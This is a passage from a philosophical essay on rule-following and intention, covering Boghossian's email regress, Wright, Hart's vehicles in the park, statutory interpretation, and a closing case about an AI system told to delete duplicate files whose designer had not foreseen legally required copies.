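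Neil's mistake about the cow is a difficulty for Ginsborg too. When he calls the cow a horse in the dark, he is also disposed to take "horse" to be the appropriate word, so his sense of what is appropriate does not show that he has made a mistake. Reiland describes a similar objection by Olivia Sultanescu, about someone who says "table" on seeing a work of art that looks like one. Ginsborg assumes that a defender of dispositions can deal with mistakes of this kind. If that assumption is wrong, her account has the same problem.

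Ginsborg also has to account for a child who feels just as strongly that 43 comes after 40. She replies that 42 really is appropriate and 43 is not, and that we don't have to give up this conviction just because somebody might not share it. This is persuasive for counting, where nearly everyone would go on in the same way. It would help the landowner less, because he and his neighbour may both know how people have used the word "trespass", and each may feel sure that his own view of the drone is the natural way to go on.

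Reiland also discusses Tyler Burge's version of primitivism, which starts from biology. Burge argues that *representation*, a mind's capacity to be about something, is a basic notion of psychology that we can't reduce to anything else, and that we inherit some of our representational capacities. On this view, an animal perceives a solid body, and not some strange alternative that has only resembled one so far, because its perceptual capacities evolved for perceiving bodies. Reiland thinks that Kripke's arguments don't affect Burge's view, since an animal doesn't perceive a body by following instructions. Evolution may explain why the landowner can see a body crossing his field, but we still need to explain how people get from such inherited capacities to language and to more sophisticated concepts like that of a trespasser, which he had to learn.

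## The email rule: how a general intention is applied to a particular case

Even if the primitivists are right that an intention has a content we can't explain in other terms, the person who has the intention must still work out what it requires in a particular case. Boghossian came to think that this step is hard to explain, whatever intentions we assume people can have.

His example is a rule about email. A person we can call Ruth intends to answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. On Monday a colleague writes to ask where the key to the stationery cupboard is, and she replies at once.

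Her prompt reply doesn't show that she is following the rule. A malicious scientist might have programmed her brain so that she answers emails like a zombie, and she would then conform to the rule without following it. Boghossian says she follows it only if it is her reason for replying. She can also follow it and fail to conform, if she doesn't notice an email has arrived. The rule need not be a good one. A gambler who thinks black is due after a run of reds will bet heavily on black, and his rule makes the bet understandable but doesn't justify it.

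### Why each step seems to need another

Ruth's rule doesn't simply tell her to write emails. It tells her to answer an email if certain conditions hold, so she has to recognize that they do. Boghossian sets out her reasoning roughly like this:

Intention: For any x, if x is an email that calls for an answer and I have just received x, answer x immediately.

Premise: This is an email that calls for an answer, and I have just received it.

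Conclusion: Answer it immediately.

Ruth is unlikely to say any of this to herself. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) says that an inference that has become automatic is still an inference. He compares such cases with the drive from home to work, which someone can know so well that she gives it no thought.

But to draw a conclusion from premises seems to be to follow a rule, in this case:

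From "If C, do A" and C, conclude "do A".

C stands for any circumstances and A for any action. The rule is closely related to *modus ponens*, which lets us conclude q from p and "if p, then q". If following a rule always means acting on an intention, Ruth needs a second intention, to draw conclusions of this form from premises of this form. That intention is also general, so to act on it she must judge that her present premises have the right form and infer that she should draw the conclusion. This inference follows a rule as well, so she needs a third intention, and so on without end, which means she could never reply about the key. She couldn't take all the steps at once either, because each inference in the series has a different conclusion, as Wright notes in *Replies Part I*.

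Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Boghossian takes Carroll's puzzle to be about how we can justify our rules of inference. His own puzzle is about how anyone can follow such a rule at all, and it arises even for fallacious rules.

He concludes that these five claims cannot all be true:

1. It is possible to follow a rule.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
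3. To accept a rule is to have an intention, or some other mental state, with a general content.
4. To act on such a state in a particular case, one must infer what it calls for there.
5. To infer is to follow a rule.

Boghossian had already used the email example in *Rules, Meaning and Intention* (2005) against Philip Pettit, whose definition of following a rule requires that one do so intentionally. Boghossian had himself taken that view in 1989.

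### Why irreducible content does not help

Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that Ruth intends to answer every such email, and not just every one that arrives before next March. A primitivist replies that her intention simply has that content. Boghossian grants this at the start of his regress argument, and asks how an intention with exactly the right content leads Ruth to answer the email about the key. Further intentions would only give her additional general contents to apply. Reiland accordingly treats Boghossian's puzzle as separate from Kripke's.

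Boghossian finds the same thought in the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines that a rule, once given a meaning, traces through the whole of space the lines along which we are to follow it. He then asks, "But if something of this sort really were the case, how would it help?" He adds that he obeys a rule blindly, without choosing.

The obvious way to avoid the regress is to give up the third claim and say that Ruth accepts the rule by being disposed to answer emails promptly. Dispositions can operate without inference, as when a fragile glass breaks. But this account again faces Kripke's objections about mistakes and finite minds. Boghossian adds that accepting a rule should explain why someone is disposed to act on it, which it cannot do if accepting the rule just is having that disposition.

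Moving the reasoning into some unconscious part of Ruth's brain doesn't help either. If a mechanism there stores the rule as a general instruction, something must still work out how it applies on Monday morning. If the mechanism stores no instruction, Ruth again has only a disposition.

Boghossian argues that we can't conclude that nobody follows rules, because we got this far by deductive reasoning, which depends on general rules. We therefore have to make sense of following a rule, but we cannot. The only way out he sees is to reject the fourth claim and treat applying a rule as primitive. The general content of Ruth's intention would then be her reason for answering this email, with no inference in between. This goes further than the primitivism about content that he already accepted, and he says it is not obvious that we can make sense of it.

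### Castling and seeing red

Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, starts with a case that has the same pattern as Ruth's reasoning. A chess player may castle if her king and rook have not yet moved, the squares between them are empty, and certain squares are not under attack. She looks at the board, remembers the game so far and infers that she may castle now. Someone who had never heard of castling could still see that the squares were empty, so we can separate what the player knows about the rule from what she knows about the position.

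Wright then tries to treat the word "red" in the same way:

Rule: If … x …, it is correct to call x "red".

Only "x is red" could fill the gap. A person could use the rule only if they could already judge that things are red, and they would then need to learn only the English word. Wittgenstein criticizes a passage of St Augustine for this picture of language, in which a small child is like a foreigner who can already think but does not know the local words.

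Wright concludes that in such basic cases people apply the word without working out what a rule requires, and their grasp of the rule doesn't supply a reason for applying it. They are still rational, since they accept correction and their judgments can give them reasons for other things they think and do. But their ability to use the word "red" isn't guided by some underlying knowledge of its rule; in Wright's phrase, "the knowledge is the competence". He offers this as Wittgenstein's view, and notes that it depends on the idea that language supplies many of our concepts, which many philosophers of mind no longer feel obliged to accept.

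Ruth can say that the email about the key calls for an answer because her colleague has asked her a question. If we ask how she knows it is a question, she may point to the word "where". She will soon run out of reasons, and will just be reading the sentence as anyone who knows English reads it.

In his 2012 replies, Wright doubts that Boghossian rejects the right claim. If Ruth follows one general rule through a week of emails, she must somehow apply it to each one, and Wright cannot see how she could do this without something like inference. He thinks it more plausible to reject the fifth claim, that to infer is always to follow a rule. He uses the term "brute rationality" for the way some steps in anyone's reasoning merely fit a rational pattern, without the person following an instruction to take them.

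Ruth also needs a reasonable belief that the email calls for an answer. If every reasonable belief came from applying a rule to another reasonable belief, she could never acquire one, so Wright's account needs basic steps here too.

He admits that his view has a drawback. We think doing the right thing differs greatly from doing it for the right reasons, and we would like to draw the same distinction in reasoning. If our most basic inferences only fit a pattern, we lose part of that distinction. He also concedes that comparing meanings with general intentions, as he did when he answered Kripke with the example of the landowner and the trespassers, offers no evident help with these regresses.

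### Whether Ruth must see that her premises support her conclusion

If some inferences do not follow rules, we need another way to tell them apart from a mere train of thought. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first. Boghossian holds that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the *Taking Condition*. It would explain why no ordinary person can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but we can't see that it does without the long proof.

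Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, recommends dropping the condition because it brings the regress back. If Ruth takes all arguments of a certain form to be good, she then has to infer that the one in front of her is good. If she takes only this particular argument to be good, she presumably inferred this from something more general, since she can handle any number of new arguments.

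Wright proposes that a person infers a conclusion if her reason for accepting it is that she accepts the premises. He compares this with a woman who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge and heads for the kitchen. Her belief and desire fully explain why she goes. She need not also think they are good reasons for going, and a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Wright does not explain what makes something a person's actual reason, and he says his proposal has difficulty with people who keep making the same fallacious inference.

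Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, keeps the Taking Condition but now thinks the regresses have solutions. In simple cases, we just see that a conclusion follows, without having to infer that it does. He also gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. Boghossian says this general intention controls the player's strokes without the player having to make any inference.

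Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the tennis player does make an inference. He hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and this belief combines with his conditional intention to produce an intention to hit a backhand now. He has no time to think it through, but not all inference is conscious. Smithies also rejects the Taking Condition. A toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" has inferred who is there, though she presumably has no idea of one claim supporting another.

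Smithies seems to be right about the tennis player, since something has to connect the general intention with the belief about this ball. But whether the player must follow a further rule to make that connection matters more than whether we call it an inference, and he doesn't have to on any of these accounts. Wright had made the same point in 2012, when he said that the step from rule to case, whatever we call it, cannot itself be a case of following a rule.

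### One email, two answers

If Ruth has to work out how her intention applies to the email in front of her, she can get it wrong. We therefore need to distinguish what an intention requires in a given case, meaning what would fulfil it there, from what the person who has it would think it requires if the case came up.

Suppose a colleague writes to Ruth, "Are we still on for Thursday? I'll book the room unless I hear from you." Ruth is free on Thursday. The colleague has asked her a question, but has also told her she need not reply if the answer is yes.

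Ruth adopted her rule because people complained that she kept them waiting. She used "calls for an answer" to mean that the sender needs to hear from her. The sender of this email doesn't, so her intention does not require a reply. But she sees the question mark, thinks this is the sort of email she had in mind, and answers within a minute. If we had shown her the email beforehand, she would have told us her rule covered it. She would have been wrong about what her intention required, and would probably admit it if a friend pointed out that nobody was waiting.

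She could also make the opposite mistake. If she has forgotten that she will be away on Thursday, she may file the email without replying, even though her colleague needs to hear from her. She understands her intention but is mistaken about her schedule.

Suppose that Ruth never meant anything so definite. She was thinking of obvious requests, like the one about the key, and nothing in her intention favours "the sender needs to hear from me" over "the sender has asked me a question". She may still answer within a minute and feel just as sure that her rule required it. We could correctly say that she takes her intention to require a reply, but she had no determinate intent about this email.

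Boghossian and Wright would disagree about how far Ruth's judgment of what she intended can differ from what she did intend. If the content of an intention does not depend on anyone's judgments, as Boghossian holds, Ruth could think the matter over carefully and still be wrong. On Wright's account of intention, her hasty judgment does not help to determine what she had intended, because she was not paying attention, but a careful one would, unless there was evidence against it. Even so, Wright warns against saying that a rule requires whatever we take it to require, which he says "effectively surrenders the notion of a requirement altogether".

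It may be hard to tell from outside whether Ruth meant something definite, because either way she answers at once that her rule covers the email. Her response to the friend's remark is some evidence. If she says, "Of course, he wasn't waiting for me," she may be recognizing what she meant all along. If she says that she had never thought about emails like that and will have to decide, she probably meant nothing so definite. But she could give the first reply even if she had meant nothing definite, since the friend has just suggested it to her.

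## Vehicles in the park: what lawmakers intended for a case they did not foresee

Ruth's friend can ask her what she meant by "calls for an answer". A court often has to apply a statute after the lawmakers who passed it have retired or died, and it must reach a decision even if they never thought about the case. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether lawmakers can have intended anything about such a case, and about what judges should do if they did not.

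The best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in a 1958 debate with the American Lon Fuller. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart argued that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Fuller replied that the words of a rule never settle a case by themselves. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe anyone meant the rule to keep out a memorial.

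Hart returned to the park in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a town council passes the ban to keep the park peaceful, with cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. Then a child arrives in a toy car with an electric motor.

Hart thinks that anyone who makes general rules for the future has two handicaps, because "we are men, not gods". The first is ignorance of fact, since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. This leads to the second, which he calls *indeterminacy of aim*. When the council passed the ban, it decided that peace in the park was worth the exclusion of cars and buses. It had never compared peace with children's pleasure in toy cars, so it had not decided which was worth more. On Hart's view, the council had no determinate intent about toy cars for anyone to discover, even with a perfect record of its members' thoughts.

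Somebody has to choose between the child's use of the toy car and the peace of the park. Hart says that this choice makes the original aim more determinate and settles what "vehicle" means for the purposes of this rule. The choice need not be arbitrary, since a judge can ask whether the toy car is enough like the clear cases in ways that matter to the rule's purpose. But whoever makes the choice is not reporting what the council decided when it voted. Hart's claim is simpler than Wright's claim about the landowner, because the landowner's later remarks help to settle what he had intended all along, while Hart's council acquires a more definite aim only when somebody makes the choice.

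The council could have avoided the choice by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, whatever the consequences. The ban would then cover the toy car, although nobody had considered whether it should. Hart thinks we should not want such rules even as an ideal, because their makers settle "in the dark" questions they can answer sensibly only when a real case comes up.

Hart says that the council has not settled the question of the toy car because it did not anticipate it. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a rule can settle cases that nobody anticipated. If a manufacturer brings out a new model of bus a week after the vote, the ban obviously covers it. Hart can accept this, because he thinks that a rule applies clearly to new cases that closely resemble familiar ones. He also says that we can safely adopt the rule against killing in advance, because very few circumstances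 would make us change our minds about the importance of protecting life, and we can list most of those, such as self-defence. A new method of murder therefore doesn't raise a new question for lawmakers, but the toy car does, because it involves an interest that the council had never weighed against peace and quiet.

### The gigantic cat

Hart borrowed the term *open texture* from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had worked with Wittgenstein. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann's 1945 example. A man says there is a cat next door, then goes in, strokes it and hears it purr. If the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, he might call it an extraordinary cat or a new species. The way people have used the word "cat" does not determine which is right.

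Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be something to which it neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply, given everything about its established use and all the other facts. Waismann thought that most words for things we observe have open texture. For example, we define gold well enough to tell it from the other metals we know, but we don't notice that our definition leaves open whether a substance would be gold if it passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

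Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it precise by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can't close the gaps in "gold" this way, because we don't know where they are until we find a case we can't classify. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother". The word was not vague, but when doctors made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child, its old use did not determine which of them was the real mother. People can choose one use or introduce new terms such as "gestational mother", but other gaps will remain.

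Many philosophers would make an exception for "gold". They think we use such words for whatever underlying nature the familiar samples share, which scientists then have to discover. If so, there may be a correct answer about the strange metal that nobody yet knows. This resembles the case where the landowner means by "trespass" whatever the law counts as trespass. A council could likewise ban whatever the national traffic laws class as a vehicle. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating gaps in a word's meaning from gaps in our knowledge. Only a gap in meaning would support the claim that there is no answer to find.

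The council could have had an intent about toy cars even though the word "vehicle" is open-textured. Its members might have discussed toy cars, decided to allow them, and then chosen a word that failed to make this clear. Conversely, Fuller's truck is definitely a vehicle, but the council may have had no intent about memorials. Hart treats indeterminacy of aim as a reason to expect unsettled cases, in addition to the limits of language.

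### Elmer Palmer's inheritance

Judges have often tried to work out what lawmakers intended for an unforeseen case by asking what the lawmakers would have said about it. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle. Falcon Chambers' *The conscience of the King* quotes him as saying that when a general law goes wrong in a particular case, we should correct it by deciding as the lawgiver would if he were present.

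A famous example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's Court of Appeals decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property. Judge Earl, writing for the majority, said that if the lawmakers had thought of such a case, "it cannot be doubted that they would have provided for it". The court ruled that Elmer could not inherit. Canale and Tuzet think this argument decided the case (*Legislative Intentions and Counterfactuals*, later published as *What the legislature did not say*). On their reading, the court cited the maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong mainly as evidence of what the lawmakers would have done.

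The American judge Richard Posner defended a method of this kind under the name *imaginative reconstruction*. According to Manning's *Statutory Pragmatism and Constitutional Structure* (2007), Posner argued that Congress is busy and makes mistakes, so its words will not always capture its purposes. He concluded that a court should try to determine what Congress would have wanted in the case at hand. Posner later moved to a more openly pragmatic approach.

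Judges find the method appealing because it seems to let them apply the lawmakers' preferences rather than their own. A judge deciding about the toy car could read the council's debates. If every speaker had complained about engine noise and exhaust fumes, she might reasonably conclude that the council would have let the child in.

### What the imagined lawmakers are told

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible situations that are most like the real one except that kangaroos have no tails. Canale and Tuzet apply this to Elmer's case. "If the legislature had considered murderers, it would have disinherited them" is true if the legislature disinherits them in all the situations where it considers the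 question that are most like the real one in relevant respects.

We can easily imagine the legislators remembering the maxim about profiting from one's own wrong and disinheriting murderers. But we can also imagine them letting murderers inherit for the reason Judge Gray gave in his dissent, that taking away the inheritance would add to the punishment for murder. Natalie Stoljar argued in 1998 that if two such possibilities are equally close to what really happened, the counterfactual is "genuinely indeterminate". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had earlier illustrated the problem by asking whether, if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French.

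The answer can also depend on how we describe the case to the imagined lawmakers. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) discusses the clause of the American constitution that guarantees equal protection of the laws. Suppose that Congress intended the clause to prohibit racial discrimination but not segregated schools, and that segregated schools are in fact a form of racial discrimination. We could then truthfully describe *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case about segregated schools, as a case about either racial discrimination or school segregation. Congress would have intended a decision for Brown under the first description and for the Board under the second.

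The councillors' answer could change in the same way. They might welcome the toy car if we told them it was nearly silent and its driver found walking difficult, but exclude it if we told them fifty more would arrive on Saturday. All of this could be true, and the councillors' past thoughts do not determine how much of it we should mention.

This objection does not affect every counterfactual equally. The council would have said no to the new model of bus however we had put the question. Canale and Tuzet accept that some claims about what lawmakers would have done are clearly true and others clearly false, with many in between. But the method works best where the lawmakers' intention was already fairly clear.

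Knowing what lawmakers would have intended does not show that they did intend it. A woman who would have accepted a marriage proposal that nobody made is not engaged. This is a particular problem for people who think a law means what its authors intended, since they consult the authors because the authors made the law. Stoljar argues that these people weaken their own case when they turn to the hypothetical intentions of imaginary authors.

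Canale and Tuzet think that judges who talk about what "the legislature" would have done may mean either the actual people who passed the statute or an imaginary legislature, such as one that keeps the whole body of law consistent or one that always avoids unjust and absurd results. In their view, the court in Elmer's case seemed to be talking about the actual lawmakers, but its argument was about the imaginary ones. If they are right, Judge Earl's confident remark is little evidence of what anyone in the New York legislature had thought.

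The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the counterfactual question. He thought that judges should follow the principles that justify a statute, even if the legislature would in fact have decided the other way. Lee (1989), in *Statutory interpretation and the counterfactual test for legislative intention*, considers Dworkin's reasons in *Law's Empire* too weak or unsound, but also rejects the test, on what he describes as a deeper ground.

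### Forty-nine senators

Dworkin also raised a difficulty that does not arise for a single person like the landowner. In *How to Read the Civil Rights Act*, a 1979 essay for The New York Review of Books, he discussed Brian Weber, a white worker at an aluminium plant in Louisiana. The company had very few black workers in skilled jobs, so it set up a training scheme that admitted one black employee for each white one. Weber did not get a place and sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employers from discriminating by race. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to two, and judges on both sides appealed to what Congress had intended.

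Dworkin thinks it likely that some members of Congress had never considered voluntary schemes of this kind, and that others were unsure whether the Act would ban them and did not want to find out. But suppose that every senator has a view, and that the Act passes by sixty votes to forty. Forty-nine of the supporters and all forty opponents believe that it bans such schemes. Dworkin says that the Senate still has no collective understanding that the Act bans them, even though eighty-nine senators believe it does, because the forty-nine could not have passed the Act on their own. The Senate also has no collective understanding that the Act permits them.

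He also points out that a legislator's opinion about what a statute will do may be only a prediction of how the courts will read it. A senator might vote for the Act while fearing that judges would use it to ban schemes he approved of. Similarly, if we ask our imagined councillors whether their rule bans toy cars, they may say "I suppose so" and wish that it didn't.

Justice Brennan, who wrote for the majority, noticed that under the Act's wording employers are not *required* to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance. He inferred that Congress had chosen not to forbid such treatment. Dworkin calls the inference fallacious. Congress had not chosen to forbid voluntary schemes, but it may not have chosen to leave them legal either, just as Hart's council chose neither to exclude toy cars nor to admit them.

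Dworkin allows that a legislature can have another kind of intention that doesn't depend on what its members think. If Congress puts a statement of purpose at the start of a statute, or passes a bill after a committee has published a report explaining it, American lawyers by convention treat the statement or report as part of what Congress enacted. When the words are unclear and there is nothing like this to guide judges, he thinks they should look for the best moral and political justification of the statute and apply the statute in a way that serves it.

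Hart would probably say that what Congress did in such a case was indeterminate until the judges decided. Dworkin says instead that the law depends partly on political morality. On his view, if voluntary schemes are fair, the Act already permitted them, whatever the senators did or did not have in mind.

### The plan that the legislature adopted

Defenders of legislative intent deny that it must be the sum of individual opinions. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains that Richard Ekins, in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), distinguishes a legislature's standing intention from its particular intentions. All the members must share the standing intention, which is a general plan for choosing more specific plans, but they need not all share the particular intentions that result. On this view, a senator who opposes a bill can still accept that the Senate has adopted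 it, and we don't have to count how many senators held each opinion about Weber's case to find out what the Senate intended.

Ekins also holds that a legislature chooses a detailed plan, not merely a goal for judges to pursue as they like. The legislature's goals can help judges understand the plan and work out its consequences, but only the plan has authority. A plan can have consequences that nobody worked out when the legislature adopted it, just as the landowner's intention had consequences for a rambler he had never thought about. This explains why the council's ban covers the new bus. It is less clear that it helps with the toy car, since the plan may have no consequence for toy cars until somebody adds to it.

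Another defence of legislative intent is that judges who claim to do without it still rely on it. The American judge Antonin Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner denied that legislatures intend anything beyond enacting a text. Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, replies that this is inconsistent with using a statute's context and purpose to resolve ambiguities and correct drafting errors. A drafting error is an error only because the writer meant something else. The lecture *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (2020), published by Lincoln's Inn, gives an English example. Lord Reid said that judges look for the true meaning of Parliament's words and "not what Parliament meant". But later in the same speech, he argued that no good draftsman would have chosen such an obscure phrase if the intention had been to deal with judgments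 like the defendant's.

These replies show how hard it is to read a statute without supposing that somebody meant something by it, but not that a legislature literally has a mind of its own. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (2025) argues that legislatures are not complex enough to have intentions of their own, over and above their members' intentions, and that we should treat legislative intent as a construction or a useful fiction.

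### What has to exist before the case arises

Ekins's account requires an intention that existed before the toy car arrived. Judges can carry out a legislature's plan for a case only if the legislature had already adopted a plan that covers it, though no member need have thought of the case. A collective understanding of the kind Dworkin describes requires more. Enough legislators must have held a view about the case itself, so Dworkin thinks courts rarely have such an understanding to discover. Dworkin's own theory doesn't require any earlier intention about the case, since a statute can have a best justification that none of its authors had in mind. Hart requires only that the council had some aim when it passed the ban, which the later choice can make more definite.

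Imaginative reconstruction is harder to classify because judges can use it in two ways. They can treat what the lawmakers would have said as evidence of an intention the lawmakers already had, or use it to fill a gap where there was no intention. The council's imagined answer about the new bus is good evidence of what it had already intended, but its imagined answer about the toy car can only fill a gap, and a judge who presents that answer as a discovery about the council's intention is mistaken.

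Elmer's case may be more like the dice game. The New York legislators could perhaps have said, as fairly as the man who objected to dice, that they did not mean heirs who murder for their inheritance. If so, Judge Earl was right about their intention, but his argument does not prove it, because legislators with no intention about murderers might have condemned Elmer just as quickly on learning what he had done.

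## The duplicate files: does a designer's intent exist before the designer is asked?

Judge Earl had to guess what the legislators would have said about Elmer Palmer. An AI system can usually ask its designer what she meant. But she answers only after hearing the question, and her answer may not match what she intended before she heard it.

Suppose that on Monday a designer asks an AI system to tidy a company's shared server. One of her instructions is "Delete duplicate files." She is thinking of photographs that somebody downloaded twice and reports with "copy (2)" in their names. On Thursday the system finds two identical copies of a signed contract for asbestos removal. One is in the safety officer's folder and the other is in the accountant's, and separate laws require each of them to keep a copy. The designer had never considered that such files might exist.

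On Monday she may have intended the system to delete one of the copies, or to keep both, or she may have had no intent either way. Wright and Boghossian do not discuss a case like this, so we have to infer their verdicts from what they say about shopping trips, trespassers and horses.

### What the provisional equation leaves open

Wright's equation for the designer is:

C → (she intends the system to delete one of the copies ↔ she judges that she intends this)

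The C-conditions require the designer to grasp the relevant concepts and to attend to the question of what she intends. She knows what files are and what deleting one means. But on Monday she is not attending to whether the system should delete a record that somebody must keep by law, so the C-conditions do not hold.

In elementary logic, a statement of the form "if C, then …" is true whenever C is false. The equation is therefore true of the designer on Monday, but it would be true whether she intended to lose one of the copies, intended to keep both, or had neither intention. If we read the arrow more strongly, as a claim about how things would be if the C-conditions held, the equation still implies only what would be true of a designer who was thinking about the contracts.

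Hossein Khani notes that Wright's account "becomes silent" when the C-conditions do not hold. He is writing about people who deceive themselves, but the same reasoning applies to someone who has never considered the matter. He adds that we cannot conclude from this silence that intention is independent of judgment. We also cannot conclude that the designer had no intent about the contracts, because the equation doesn't settle whether the driver who changes gear without thinking about it intends to do so, and she certainly does.

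Someone might object that we are applying the equation to the wrong question. On Monday the designer did attend to whether she wanted the system to delete duplicates, and judged that she did. The equation applies to that judgment, so by default she had the general intention. Wright compared general intentions with statements of the form "all F are G". If the accountant's copy is a duplicate, it seems to follow that she intended the system to delete it, whether or not she had thought of it.

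This combines two of Wright's ideas, and it would give us an answer before anyone asked the designer. But the answer depends on what she meant by "duplicate". She may have meant any extra copy whose contents exactly match another file's, or a spare copy that nobody needs. Her judgment on Monday, "I intend the system to delete duplicates", would be correct in either case, so we cannot use it to work out which she meant. The landowner's judgment that he intends to prosecute trespassers leaves the case of the neighbour's drone undecided for the same reason.

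*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* quotes Wright's claim that what makes statements about a person's intentions true or false is "in the first instance, nothing but the details of the subject's self-conception". On Monday the designer thinks of herself as wanting a tidy server, but not as wanting to keep or delete legal records. If only her self-conception counts, she has no determinate intent about the contracts on Monday. The words "in the first instance" allow other facts to count as well. But when Wright discusses self-deception, he uses these other facts to overrule a person's opinion, and on Monday the designer has no opinion about the contracts.

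### Judgments that nobody makes

In *Truth and Objectivity*, Wright sometimes treats cases outside the C-conditions as decided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that provisional equations show how the truths about a subject are "bounded by the deliverances of best opinion", which leaves it unclear what is true where nobody has a best opinion. But when he says that colours need not change if everyone becomes colour-blind, he lets judgments that nobody makes settle the colours of things.

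We could try the same idea on the designer:

She intends P ↔ (if the C-conditions held, she would judge that she intends P)

This counterfactual version applies Wright's basic equation to intention, but he gave up that equation because of cases like the chameleon. His remark about colour-blindness does not remove the problem, because attending to a question can easily affect what someone intends, whereas good eyesight does not affect the colour of a tomato. The counterfactual version therefore goes beyond what Wright's account of intention commits him to.

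The counterfactual version is attractive because it allows for a fact about the designer's intent on Monday, before anyone asks her. Suppose that as she typed her instruction, someone had asked whether the system should delete a contract that the accountant was legally obliged to keep. She would have said, "Of course not." On the counterfactual version, she therefore already intended the system to keep both copies. This fits how people talk when they say that someone "would never have wanted that". It also gives the right result for the driver, who, if asked, would have told a passenger at once that she intended to change gear.

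### When asking creates the intention

The difficulty is that the designer learns something from the question. She had not been thinking about the law, and when she hears that the accountant has to keep the contract, she gains a reason to leave it alone. She may form the intention only then.

Philosophers know this problem from work on dispositions. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a dead electric wire fitted with a device called an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. If a conductor touched the wire, current would flow. But the wire is not live now, so being live can't consist in the truth of that conditional. Similarly, it may be true that the designer would judge, if asked, that she intended to keep both copies, although she has no such intention until someone asks.

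Martin's device can also work in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead whenever a conductor touches it. Imagine that on Monday the designer's manager told her the server was nearly full, and she decided that the second copy of every file had to be deleted, whoever owned it. If someone had then asked what she intended and mentioned the law, she would have taken fright and said she meant the system to keep both contracts. The counterfactual version implies that she had already intended this. In fact she had intended the opposite, and the question would have changed her mind.

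She might also have given an answer that nobody would count as her earlier intention. Perhaps, after a moment's thought, she would have told the system to move one copy to an archive and send the accountant a link. Taken strictly, the counterfactual version would then imply that on Monday she intended the accountant to receive a link.

The passenger's question about the gears is different because it gives the driver no new reason to change gear. She already knows she is coming to a hill, and the question only directs her attention to what she is about to do. Asking the designer about a photograph that someone has downloaded twice would be similar. Her answer about the contracts, however, depends on information in the question, so it is much weaker evidence of what she intended before she was asked. She would answer quickly, but that does not strengthen the evidence, since people can also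 make an easy decision quickly.

*Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* considers several ways of protecting formulas like the counterfactual version from such examples. One, from Johnston, is to refer explicitly to dispositions instead of what would happen. Martin's dead wire is not itself disposed to carry current when a conductor touches it, because it will do so only if the device interferes. Similarly, we could say that if the designer was already disposed on Monday to judge that she intended to keep both copies, then she did intend to keep them.

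She probably was disposed to say "keep both", because she respects the law and does not want to get her colleagues into trouble. But these facts would lead her to say it whether she was recognizing an intention she already had or forming a new one, so her disposition cannot show which she would be doing. Her general respect for the law may be an intention that covers the contracts. If so, that intention settles the case, and what she would say is only evidence of it.

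We could also vary the favourable conditions from case to case. Photographic paper darkens in daylight, for example, so we might require a dimmer light for judging its colour. For the designer, we would need a way to draw her attention to the contracts without giving her any new reasons. But the contracts differ from the photographs because the law requires people to keep them. We can't mention this without giving her a new reason, but if we don't mention it, she will think we are asking about ordinary duplicates.

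### What she may have meant by "duplicate"

On Boghossian's view, the designer's intention has its content on Monday, whatever she would say if asked. Boghossian points out that if he means *horse* by "horse", there are truths about how he ought to apply the word to animals in Imperial Armenia, whether or not he has ever thought about Armenia. The designer's word "duplicate" may likewise apply to files she has never thought about.

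If by "duplicate" she meant any extra copy whose contents exactly match another file's, then one of the contracts was a duplicate, and she intended the system to delete it. She may be horrified to learn this on Thursday, and that would be a good reason to change the instruction, but on Boghossian's view it does not change what she intended on Monday.

If by "duplicate" she meant a spare copy that nobody needs, neither contract was one, and her instruction did not cover them. It does not follow that she intended the system to keep both, because an intention about duplicates implies nothing about other files. She would need a second intention, that the system should leave other files alone. Most people who hand over a job like this probably have one.

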